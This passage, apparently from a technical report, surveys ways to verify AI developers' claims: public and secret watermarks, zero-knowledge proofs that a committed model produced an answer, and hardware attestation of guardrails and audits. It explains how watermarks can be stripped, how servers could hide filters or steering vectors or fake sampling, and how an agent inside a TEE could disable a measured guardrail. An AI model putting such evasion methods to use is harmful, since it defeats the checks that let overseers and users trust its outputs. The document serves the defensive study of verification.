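Huang and colleagues restrict detection to parties the developer names in advance, such as a regulator and several newspapers. Each can run the test without the developer's help, and everyone else sees ordinary text. By design, these parties can't prove their result to anyone else, because they could have produced an equally convincing text themselves. An optional feature lets the developer prove publicly that a text is its own, but a regulator couldn't use it to publish evidence against the developer.

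### The search for a robust public watermark

A watermark would be more useful if it survived any edit that preserved the content. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) studied such watermarks for images in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. Their design signs an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what an image shows, and hides the embedding and signature in the image. They proved that the watermark is robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable if similar images always have similar embeddings and nobody can find dissimilar images with similar embeddings.

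Existing embedding models don't meet that condition when an attacker can examine them. The team scored each model on how well it separated pairs of matching images from pairs of different ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best version of one model, SSCD, scored 0.986 on ordinary images. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, it scored 0.057, so it got most comparisons backwards. Another model, DINOv2, resisted the attack somewhat better, but the attack could defeat every model the team tested.

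Lin and colleagues respond that a property-preserving hash rules out this kind of attack, since it is computationally infeasible to find two distant texts that the hash treats as close. But their proof depends on defining "close" as differing in few bits, whereas an embedding is designed to capture what people mean by similar. So far, researchers have proved security only for the narrower measure. Milis and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no cryptographic watermark was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

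Keeping the detector secret doesn't solve the problem either. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without the key, the detector or even knowledge of the method. The assumptions are that the attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt, and can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and together can lead from one good answer to any other.

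The attacker makes one change at a time and keeps it only if quality doesn't fall. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A watermark with a low false-positive rate can mark only a small share of those, so the final text is probably unmarked. In experiments with Llama 2 7B, the attack reduced the average score of a red-green watermark from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6. When the attack succeeded, GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original text to the altered one.

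The theorem concerns a text's quality, not its meaning. It covers a student who can replace one essay with another that would earn the same grade, but not someone who leaks a memo as evidence and needs to keep what it says. It also excludes weak watermarks, which are guaranteed to survive only specified changes. The hidden signature is a weak watermark, so the theorem doesn't contradict its guarantee. The theorem also doesn't apply to a prompt with only one good answer, but a watermark can't work there anyway.

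### Which claims a public signature supports

A valid signature is strong evidence for a presence claim about one text. It shows that the holder of the secret key signed a block the text contains, and anyone can confirm this without the developer's help. The verifier has to know that the public key is the developer's and assume that nobody has stolen the secret key. In the original scheme, the signature covers only a short block. A negative result is again weak evidence.

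Public detection also makes it easier to check a claim that every long answer carries the watermark. A customer can test every answer she receives, and many customers can pool their results, but they learn nothing about answers that nobody tests. Short answers can't carry a full signature.

A public-key watermark still cannot support an absence claim, because the server could use a second secret key to identify the customer, as it could with a secret-key watermark. Many different blocks of text give the right bit, and the server could use the second key to choose among them. Fairoze and colleagues used BLS signatures, which allow only one valid signature for each message and key, but this only stops the server from hiding a customer number in the signature itself.

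The method also cannot reveal a filter or a steering vector. The server draws its candidate blocks from whatever the model produces, and signs the opening block without any record of the prompt, weights or activations behind it. If Anthropic had used such a watermark on Fable 5, a long answer weakened by the hidden safeguard would still have carried a valid signature.

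## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced an answer

A signature hidden in the text covers only the words of an answer. A proof of inference covers the computation that produced them. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights and later attaches to an answer a proof that those weights produced it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as

*y = F(W, x, r)*

where *y* is the answer, *x* the prompt, *W* the committed weights, *r* the random seed for sampling, and *F* an exact description of the model's calculations. The verifier can check the proof without having the weights.

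Until recently, producing these proofs took far too long for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces them for a 400-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor (GPU). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to check that no routing service or attacker has substituted another model.

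### From a language model to whole-number arithmetic

The developer first commits to the weights. A common method is to hash them in small pieces, then hash the hashes together in pairs until one short value remains. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

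Next, the developer has to convert the model's arithmetic to whole numbers, because proof systems work in a finite field. In the simplest case, that field is the set of remainders after division by a prime *p*. Sable, Solberg's system, uses *p* = 2,130,706,433. Since a model's weights are fractions, the developer multiplies them by a fixed number and rounds the results.

Working with remainders could let a prover cheat. Modulo 23, for example, 5 × 5 equals 2, so a prover could pass off 2 as the true product. Solberg prevents this by proving that no relevant result is large enough to wrap around. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers is at most 2²⁹, about a quarter of *p*.

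### A random test for matrix products

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose a layer's input *X* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and its weights *W* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *Y* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, tests such a product with a random number *z*. If it is correct, then

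*Y₁₁ + zY₁₂ + z²Y₂₁ + z³Y₂₂ = (X₁₁ + z²X₂₁)(W₁₁ + zW₁₂) + (X₁₂ + z²X₂₂)(W₂₁ + zW₂₂)*

for every *z*. At *z* = 3, the left side is 19 + 66 + 387 + 1,350 = 1,822, and the right side is 28 × 23 + 38 × 31 = 1,822.

If the server submitted 51 instead of 50, the left side would be 1,849 and the test would fail. If it received *z* = 3 before submitting *Y*, it could submit (22, 21) as the top row and pass, because the two errors cancel at that value. It therefore has to commit to *Y* before it receives *z*. A wrong 2-by-2 product can pass for at most three values of *z*, so with two billion possible values it would pass at most about once in 700 million attempts.

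For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, a wrong product could pass the test for up to 16.8 million values of the random number, or 0.8% of Sable's field. Practical systems therefore draw their random numbers from a larger set, with about 2¹²⁴ members in Sable. Computing a product of this size takes about 69 billion multiplications, while proving it with Wang's test takes on the order of 34 million.

Sable uses a related method, the **sumcheck protocol**, to reduce a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one number. For example, a prover might claim that the values of *f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab* add up to 18 when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. The prover sends the sum over *b* alone, which is 5 + 8*a*. The verifier checks that this expression equals 5 when *a* is 0 and 13 when *a* is 1, which add up to 18. Then she picks a random *a*, say 7, for which the expression equals 61.

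The prover now sends *f(7, b) = 15 + 31b*, and she checks that its values for *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, which are 15 and 46, add up to 61. She picks *b* = 2 and gets 77. She then needs only evidence that *f(7, 2)* is 77. The prover supplies it using a commitment that lets it prove the value at one point. This sum of four terms took two rounds, and a sum of a billion terms would take 30.

### Softmax, activations and the joins between layers

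Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, which can't be computed directly in finite-field arithmetic. Proof systems use lookup tables instead. A public table lists a rounded output for every allowed input, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table. The same method works for activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a model applies between matrix products.

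In the earlier example, "fast", "quick" and "rapid" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. The server subtracts the highest score from each and looks up the exponentials of 0, −1 and −2. If the table stores exponentials multiplied by 1,000, the results are 1,000, 368 and 135. Dividing each by their sum, 1,503, gives the same probabilities as before: 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. To prove a division, the prover can supply the quotient and remainder, then prove that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the number being divided and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

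One equation can check all the lookups together. If the prover used the values *sᵢ*, and the table entry *tⱼ* occurs *mⱼ* times among them, then

*Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)*

for a random *β*. With a table of 1, 4 and 9 and lookups of 4, 4 and 9, both sides equal 0.5 at *β* = 1. If the prover had used a 5, which isn't in the table, no set of counts fixed in advance would balance the equation except at a few unlucky values of *β*. One 16,384-token sequence through the open model Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups. That is more than *p*, so the counts themselves could wrap around, and Solberg splits the lookups into smaller groups.

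The prover also has to show that each layer starts from the numbers the previous layer produced. Otherwise it could prove every layer correctly on unrelated inputs. *NanoZK* (2026) publishes a hash of the numbers passed between layers, and the verifier checks that neighbouring proofs fit the same chain of hashes. Wang instead merges the proofs in pairs until one remains, and the size of that final proof doesn't grow with the model. Either way, a server that secretly added a steering vector between two layers couldn't complete the proof, because one layer's output would no longer match the next layer's input.

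### Keeping the weights secret

These checks alone don't hide the weights. Each proof reveals more facts about the prover's secret function, such as the 77 in the sumcheck example. Zero-knowledge systems mask these facts with random numbers. Sable's main proof has no such masking, and Solberg estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it is meant for open-weight models.

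FlashProve hides the weights. Its team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol accepts true statements, rejects false ones and reveals nothing else. According to Pogorelec, however, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, and the prover hasn't been formally verified. A bug in the verifier could let a false proof through, and a bug in the prover could leak weights.

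### Rounding and random choices

The proof covers only the whole-number version of the model, so the developer has to serve that version to customers. Ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, and their rounding depends on details such as how many requests the server handles together. A developer couldn't serve the original model and attach proofs from the whole-number version, because the two would often give different answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia text. If the disagreements were independent, a 20-token answer would match only about 5% of the time.

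The conversion can change a model's answers without making them worse. On two Qwen3 models, it changed scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics by at most 1.7 percentage points. For an effect claim, though, the conversion is itself a change to the model, and it affects every customer.

Song (2026) tries to avoid the problem in *FlashProve-Next* by proving answers from ordinary floating-point servers. A proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the argument that the proof reveals nothing is still unresolved. Any method that tolerates rounding differences must also keep the tolerance too small to hide a weak steering vector.

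The proof must cover the random draws too. The server can choose a word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and writing "fast" if it is below 0.665, "quick" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "rapid" otherwise. If the server could set this number itself, it could write "quick" every time and still prove that the word was a possible output of the model. As Pal and colleagues point out, a provider can claim to have drawn any token whose probability is above zero.

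The randomness therefore has to be fixed before the server can see what answer it would produce. In Sable, the customer sends a random number with her request, and the server derives every random draw from it. A developer that watermarks its text would also use its secret key at this step, so it would have to commit to the key, as in PVMark.

FlashProve doesn't check sampling. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof shows only that one token was the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional rule checks every token of an answer but also accepts tokens other than the top choice. If the server cuts an answer short, FlashProve accepts it as complete, whereas Sable proves that the model stopped where it should have.

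### The cost of a 500-token answer

In 2024 the main system for language models was zkLLM, which proves one forward pass, the calculation that produces the next token. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds per pass for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which would be about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter version. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a time below 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters.

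Proving the whole answer at once has since saved much more time. A server has to generate tokens one after another, but once the answer exists, the prover has all of them and can check every position in a single pass. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the finished sequence instead of repeating the generation inside the proof.

The speeds reported for two other systems need some caution. *NANOZK*, the conference version of *NanoZK*, gives a proving time of 43 seconds "on GPT-2 scale transformers". According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, this is the time for one component of a layer, including setup, and the largest complete layer the team measured was a sixth as wide as GPT-2's. At the projected 68 seconds per layer, proving a single pass through GPT-2's 12 layers one at a time would take about 14 minutes. noze also covers Attestable,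 a start-up that published fast results in August 2026. As of 12 August, the company hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat its tests.

The last column below gives the estimated proving time for a 500-token answer, based on each system's published speed. The hardware differs, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | 500 tokens |
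|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 7B | One forward pass | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | 50 hours |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | One token | Under 25 s | – | – | Up to 3.5 hours |
| NANOZK, 2026 | GPT-2 size | Part of one layer | 43 s | 6.9 kB | 0.02 s | – |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 | Whole answer | 174 tokens a minute | – | 1–3.7 s | 2.9 minutes |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | Whole answer | 86 tokens a minute | – | 1–3.7 s | 5.8 minutes |
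| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | Up to 16,000 tokens | 53–77 tokens a second | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 0.2–0.6 s | 6–9 s |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One token by default, whole answer by a looser rule | 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | 17 s | 9 s by the looser rule |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | Whole answer | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | 11 s |

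The zkLLM estimate comes from Pal and colleagues, who needed 35,860 seconds to prove 100 tokens. The FlashProve estimate assumes that the prompt and answer fill a window of 1,024 tokens. If the developer made a separate default proof for each of the 500 tokens, the total would be about 78 minutes. FlashProve reaches its full speed only when it proves 24 windows together, so a customer would wait nearly four minutes for a proof that used nine seconds of GPU time.

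Progress in proving large models' answers has been fast. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as generating the answers, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much as its own server. Attestation by trusted hardware needs much less computation, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

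At these rates, a large service could not afford to prove every answer, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to its computing costs. An auditor would need proofs of 10,000 randomly chosen answers for a good chance of detecting Fable 5's original safeguard, and producing them would take about 26 GPU-hours at FlashProve's speed. The developer would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the auditor had chosen. Some weakened answers might also pass FlashProve's looser rule, since they can consist of words that the unaltered model could plausibly have produced.

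### Cryptographic assumptions

The soundness of Sable and FlashProve depends on hash functions being hard to attack, while zkLLM and Wang's system also depend on hard problems about elliptic curves. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses the companies had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm and, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes, leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected. There is no public evidence that the weaknesses affect any of these proof systems, but zkLLM and Wang's system can't be assumed safe from them.

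### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Pal and colleagues' method needs less computation and builds on privacy-preserving inference, in which a provider runs a model on a prompt it can't read. The user hides three test tokens at random positions in her prompt and sets the model's attention so that they don't affect the rest. She already knows what scores the genuine model gives for these tokens, so if the returned scores match, the provider probably ran that model. With a 100-token prompt, the test tokens could be in any of 176,851 combinations of positions, so a provider is unlikely to guess where they are.

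A provider could still skip one token at random and escape detection 97% of the time. To prevent this, a second version adds one of 100 noise patterns to every token of the prompt, and a small predictor later identifies the pattern from the model's output. The predictor is right about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, a user who required a match at all 128 positions of a prompt would reject an honest provider about 72% of the time. She would have to allow some mismatches, which would make it easier for a provider to cheat.

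The second version took 2,260 seconds for a 100-token answer from Llama 2 7B, about a sixteenth of zkLLM's time. At that rate, 500 tokens would take a little over three hours, much longer than the newest zero-knowledge systems need, even for larger models. The method also assumes that the weights are public and that the two servers sharing the computation don't collude. It therefore suits a company hosting an open model better than it suits Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights secret and needs to read prompts to filter them.

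Proving only part of the computation also saves time. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to the numbers at every join between chunks of the model, then proves a few chunks chosen at random. For TinyLlama, a small open model, proving the first and last chunks plus five chosen at random from the other 45 took 22% of the time of a full proof. A steering vector added in one of those 45 chunks would escape detection eight times out of nine. If the developer steered every answer this way, independently checking 26 answers would give a 95% chance of detecting the steering.

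*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that checks only a path of individual values through the model. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12 milliseconds, but the method gives up cryptographic soundness for this speed. The proof also contains the weights along the path, so the method is poorly suited to a developer that wants to keep its model secret.

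### Proofs of fine-tuning

A verifier may also want to know how a developer made an adapter. *VeriLoRA*, presented by Liao, Wang and colleagues in February 2026, describes how a developer can prove that it carried out low-rank fine-tuning correctly. For each training step, the proof covers the model's output on the training examples, the calculation of how each adapter weight should change to reduce the error, and the change itself. The weights and training data stay secret. The system works on open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

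*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a more recent system for proving training, covers models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Its proving times are sums of times measured for separate operations on synthetic data, so they are weaker evidence of how long it would take to prove a complete training run.

A developer could use such a proof to show that an adapter came from a committed base model, a committed data set and a stated training procedure. An auditor who read the data in private could then confirm, for example, that it contained only questions about training frontier models. The developer would use the same commitment to the adapter in its proofs of inference, which would link the adapter to particular answers.

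This evidence concerns where the adapter came from, not what it does. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one subject often changes answers about others, so a developer could prove every step of the adapter's training and still be wrong to claim that it affects only chip design.

### A secret filter or steering vector as a provable statement

A developer could prove that it used a secret filter and steering vector by adding a few equations to a proof of inference. It first publishes commitments to the weights *W*, the filter *f*, and the steering vector *v* together with its strength *α* and the layer where it acts. It then proves that it knows secret values that match these commitments and satisfy

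*b = f(x)*

*h′ = h + bαv*

*y = F(W, x, r), with h′ replacing h at the chosen layer*

Here *b* is 1 if the filter selects the request and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is the list of activations. For a presence claim, the developer also proves that *b* = 1.

In the earlier steering example, *h* was (2.8, 1.2) and *αv* was (−1, 0.5). Multiplying by 10 gives whole numbers, (28, 12) and (−10, 5). If *b* = 1, the next layer must start from their sum, (18, 17), and the proof lets the verifier confirm that it does without seeing any of these numbers. A layer with 5,000 activations needs only 5,000 of these additions per token, which is negligible next to the matrix products. A filter takes more computation to prove because it is itself a model, though usually a much smaller one.

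The developer can treat the other interventions similarly. For a hidden instruction, it commits to the text and proves that the model processed that text followed by the customer's question. Song's system already keeps hidden prompts and reasoning secret. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts, one for each kind of operation, which should make it easier to add a filter or a steering step. The customer has to compare *x* and *y* with the text she sent and received. If a server rewrote her question or replaced the answer outside the proved computation, the texts won't match.

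An evader who sees a proof that *b* = 1 learns that his request triggered the filter. To avoid this, the developer can keep *b* secret and prove only the three equations. The verifier then learns from the proof that the server followed the committed rule, but not whether the filter selected the request. The answer may still reveal this, for example if it is a refusal.

The same equations close a gap in the earlier audit of a million log entries, where the developer could weaken an answer but still record a 0. If each committed entry is the value of *b*, the proof for each answer ties its entry to the computation that produced it. Proving all one million answers at FlashProve's speed would take about 2,600 GPU-hours, so a developer might prove only a random sample and accept a less certain result.

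### Interventions inside the committed model

A developer can also put the intervention into the model before committing to it. To weaken answers about chip design, it could merge an adapter into the weights, commit to the result, and then give a valid proof for every answer. It could do the same with a steering vector that acts on every request by storing the vector as a bias, a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds to its output. If it trained the model to recognise the subject, it wouldn't need a separate filter. The proof would show that the committed model produced the answer, but not that the model was unaltered. A claim that the model contains no hidden intervention would require evidence about what the committed model does on every possible request.

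This matters less for open-weight models. Sable's commitment is a hash that anyone can recompute from the published weights, using a public conversion program. A customer who rents Qwen2.5-32B from a hosting company could therefore confirm that her answer came from the published model. The proof would be stronger evidence than a statistical comparison of answers, and it would cover each answer separately.

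Claude has no published weights to compare with. According to Constantin, Anthropic suggests that independent evaluators could use proofs to confirm that they are testing the model customers receive. Their findings would then apply to every answer with a valid proof under the same commitment. But if the evaluators missed a behaviour that affects three requests in ten thousand, the proofs wouldn't reveal it either.

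The proofs are better suited to checking claims that every customer gets the same model. If all customers check their answers against the same published commitment, and the proved computation depends only on the prompt and the random seed, the developer can't give one customer a weaker model without failing the check. The commitment has to include the filters and hidden prompts as well as the weights, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. The verifier also needs to know every input to the computation, because if a filter could read the customer's account number, the developer could treat customers differently and still prove that it had followed the same committed rule for all of them.

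## Attestation by trusted hardware

The hardware of a trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a statement about an answer in about a tenth of a second, far less time than a proof of inference takes. But the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip, and often the company that hosts it.

### A signed statement about one answer

Remote attestation begins with the hash that the hardware computes when it loads a program, known as the program's measurement, *m*. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how to extend this evidence to a single answer. Suppose the program *f* takes a user's question *x* and some secret data *s*, and returns the answer *r = f(x, s)*. It also computes

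*d = Hash(x, r)*

and passes *d* to the hardware, which signs *m* and *d* together with a protected key. The user then makes three checks. The signature has to lead back to the manufacturer's published certificate. The measurement *m* has to match the one she computes from the published code of *f*. Finally, *d* has to match the hash of the question she sent and the answer she received.

If an ordinary server altered the question on its way in or the answer on its way out, *d* would no longer match the user's own copy. An attestation that covered only the program would not detect either change.

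The hardware signs whatever value the program supplies for *d*, without checking that it is correct, so a dishonest program could supply the hash of a conversation that never took place. The value is good evidence only because the user, or someone she trusts, has read *f* and knows that it hashes the real question and answer.

### From the processor to the GPU

Large models do most of their calculations on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. If the TEE covered only the processor, the machine's owner could alter the calculations on the GPU, for example by adding a steering vector, without changing any of the code that the processor had hashed.

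*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to both chips, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The processor's TEE holds a whole virtual machine, a software computer with its own operating system. At startup, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys that protect everything passing between them. The GPU also produces a signed statement about its firmware and settings, which the virtual machine includes in its attestation. The verifier compares the processor's measurements with reference values from Intel and the GPU's with reference values from Nvidia. If the developer used an ordinary GPU, the GPU's signed statement would be missing.

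The software inside the virtual machine also hashes the model's weights, the prompt and the answer. For a longer chat, it hashes the earlier exchanges too, so a user who kept her own copy can detect an exchange the developer inserted.

Hashing the weights takes most of the extra time. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, one short answer took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5. Measurement, which includes the hashing, took 27 seconds, and producing the signed statements took less than one. In a session of 50 prompts, the software hashed the model only once, so the total rose by about 13%, from 227 seconds to 256. Sessions with two smaller models took 4% and 7% longer. The comparison runs also took place inside a TEE, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the TEE itself.

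Chantasantitam and colleagues also verified their security protocol with a program designed for that purpose. The result holds if the chips work as described and nobody physically tampers with them.

### A public guardrail around a private agent

A guardrail is software that checks what an AI agent receives, writes and does, and blocks anything that breaks its rules. Someone who chats with another person's agent online can't tell whether it runs the guardrail its developer advertises. Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail for developers who want to prove this without publishing their agents.

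The guardrail sits inside a wrapper, a program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The guardrail and wrapper are open source, and the hardware hashes them at startup. The developer then loads the agent as secret input, so the hash covers the guardrail but not the agent, whose prompts stay secret.

The team tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. The wrapper ran in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE. One guardrail used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, and another used Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

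To simulate tampering, the team changed a line of guardrail code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The user's checks detected the change every time. This shows the software works as intended, but hashes and signatures are designed to catch these kinds of change. The team didn't try to break into the TEE.

Generating a response took 25% longer in the TEE on one set of questions and 38% longer on the other, where the average rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. The guardrails ran 28% to 30% more slowly. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds.

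The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough. The main reason is that Nitro has to hold the guardrail's entire software system in memory. That comes to about $140 a month instead of $8, before any fees for the language models. A large AI company wouldn't pay 18.5 times as much, because it already uses much bigger machines.

GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on other companies' servers. The attestation shows that the wrapper sent them the right requests, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service. But if OpenAI had quietly weakened GPT-5.1, every attestation would still have been valid. The model itself would have to run inside an attested TEE to cover such a change.

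The team also put an agent on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask for an attestation during a chat. In one example, a user asks whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. This version hashes only the answer, not the question, so the user can confirm that the answer passed through the guardrail but not that the agent wrote it in reply to her question.

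Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.56 out of 1. If the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also keep adjusting a private agent until its harmful answers get through. A financial agent, for example, could then give misleading advice with a valid attestation.

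If the secret part is an agent that can run commands inside the TEE, it might also disable the guardrail after the hardware has measured it, without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the secret input to prompts and other material that the machine can't execute. The same precaution would apply to a developer that loaded a secret filter.

### Attested test results

A developer can also attest to how a model performed on a test. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, apply this idea to model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and performance. A small program inside an Intel TEE takes a model *M* and a test set *D*, calculates the score *a*, and has the hardware sign

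*h(M), h(D), a*

where *h* is a hash function. Another program signs the hashes of the model, a question and its answer. If both statements contain the same *h(M)*, the verifier knows that her answer came from a model with that score, although she has never seen the weights. She still has to judge whether the test was a good one, so an outside organisation can sign a certificate for the test set.

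Duddu and colleagues used models with at most 15 million parameters. Chantasantitam and colleagues later applied the method to language models with up to 8 billion. Running MMLU, the general knowledge test, with attestation took up to 3% longer than without it when the questions fitted in memory, and 8% to 13% longer when the software read them from disk. Attesting to a fine-tuning run added less than 3% to the time. A developer could use these statements to link an adapter to its training data and then to particular answers, as with VeriLoRA, the zero-knowledge system for proving fine-tuning.

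*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions because the developer could train the model to answer them.

The TEE runs a public program and creates a pair of encryption keys. It attests to the program and the public key, so both parties know that only this program can decrypt what they send. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the uploaded code from interfering with the rest of the program, and releases only the overall result. A signed statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test goes into a public log.

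When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If the hashes differ, the program stops. Otherwise the customer gets her answer with an attestation that covers the model, its audit result, her prompt and the answer. If the answer shows that the audit missed something, she can take the attestation to a regulator.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It processed 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

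| | TEE | Processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the test in the TEE was 2.2 times as expensive as running it on an ordinary processor. It was about 48 times as expensive as running it on a GPU, mostly because the TEE had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version with a protected GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

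The general knowledge score was lower without the GPU partly because the team had to round the weights to 4 bits to fit them into memory. The protocol lets a developer attest that a small model is a rounded version of a larger one, then present the small model's audit as an approximation of the larger model's. That may be acceptable for a general knowledge score, but it is much weaker evidence about a hidden intervention, which could act differently after rounding.

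### Confidential inference services

Companies have mostly adopted TEEs to keep data private, not to check claims about models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a model could be run so that a cloud company can't read the customer's prompts or the developer's weights. It doesn't state that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

In the design, the program inside the TEE is a loader that contains no secrets. The encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage, and a separate key server holds the key. The loader sends the key server an attestation, and the server releases the key only if the measurement in the attestation is on its approved list. The loader then decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts the model. The GPU can have its own TEE, as the H100 does. Alternatively, the processor's TEE can take sole control of an ordinary GPU, but the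 data then travels between them unencrypted.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the loader's source code. Each party also needs to know that the running program matches that source. One solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash.

The loader works with many different models, which saves the developer work, but its measurement would also stay the same if the developer replaced a model with a weakened version. For someone checking a claim to detect the change, the loader would also have to hash the weights and include the hash in the attestation, as the systems by Duddu, Chantasantitam and their colleagues do.

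The Canadian AI company Cohere launched a commercial service of this kind on 16 September 2026, at no extra charge to its Model Vault customers, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026). The new service combines Nvidia GPUs with Intel or AMD processors. Kerner found it unclear at launch whether customers could check every request or only the machine's startup. The service's documentation, *Remote Attestation*, describes a check before each session and an attestation certificate with every response.

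Software on the customer's computer compares the measurements with a signed list of approved values. It examines evidence from AMD processors itself, while an Intel service examines evidence from Intel processors and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. If anything doesn't match, the software doesn't send the prompt. Cohere describes its serving code as open source and reproducibly built, so an outsider can work out where the approved values come from.

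Cohere says the hardware's measurements include the firmware, the operating system's core, the "inference workload" and the rules for running it. Cohere doesn't specify whether the workload includes the model's weights, filters and system prompt. A customer checking for hidden interventions would need to know this, because changing any of the three could change the model's answers.

### Attesting to secret code

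Suppose Anthropic had run Fable 5 with its original safeguard in a TEE and published the measurement. Customers could have confirmed that the same program handled all their requests. But the measurement is a hash, so they couldn't have used it to tell whether that program contained a filter, a steering vector or neither. A hash is informative only to someone who knows what code it came from, and a developer with a secret method doesn't want to publish all the code.

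A developer could get around this by publishing the wrapper and loading the filter as secret input. This reverses the arrangement in Proof-of-Guardrail, which keeps the agent secret and makes the filter public. For a safeguard like Fable 5's, the public code would add the secret steering vector only when the secret filter fires, the same rule as in the zero-knowledge version. The attestation would have to include commitments to the filter, the vector and the weights, or the developer could swap them without changing the measurement.

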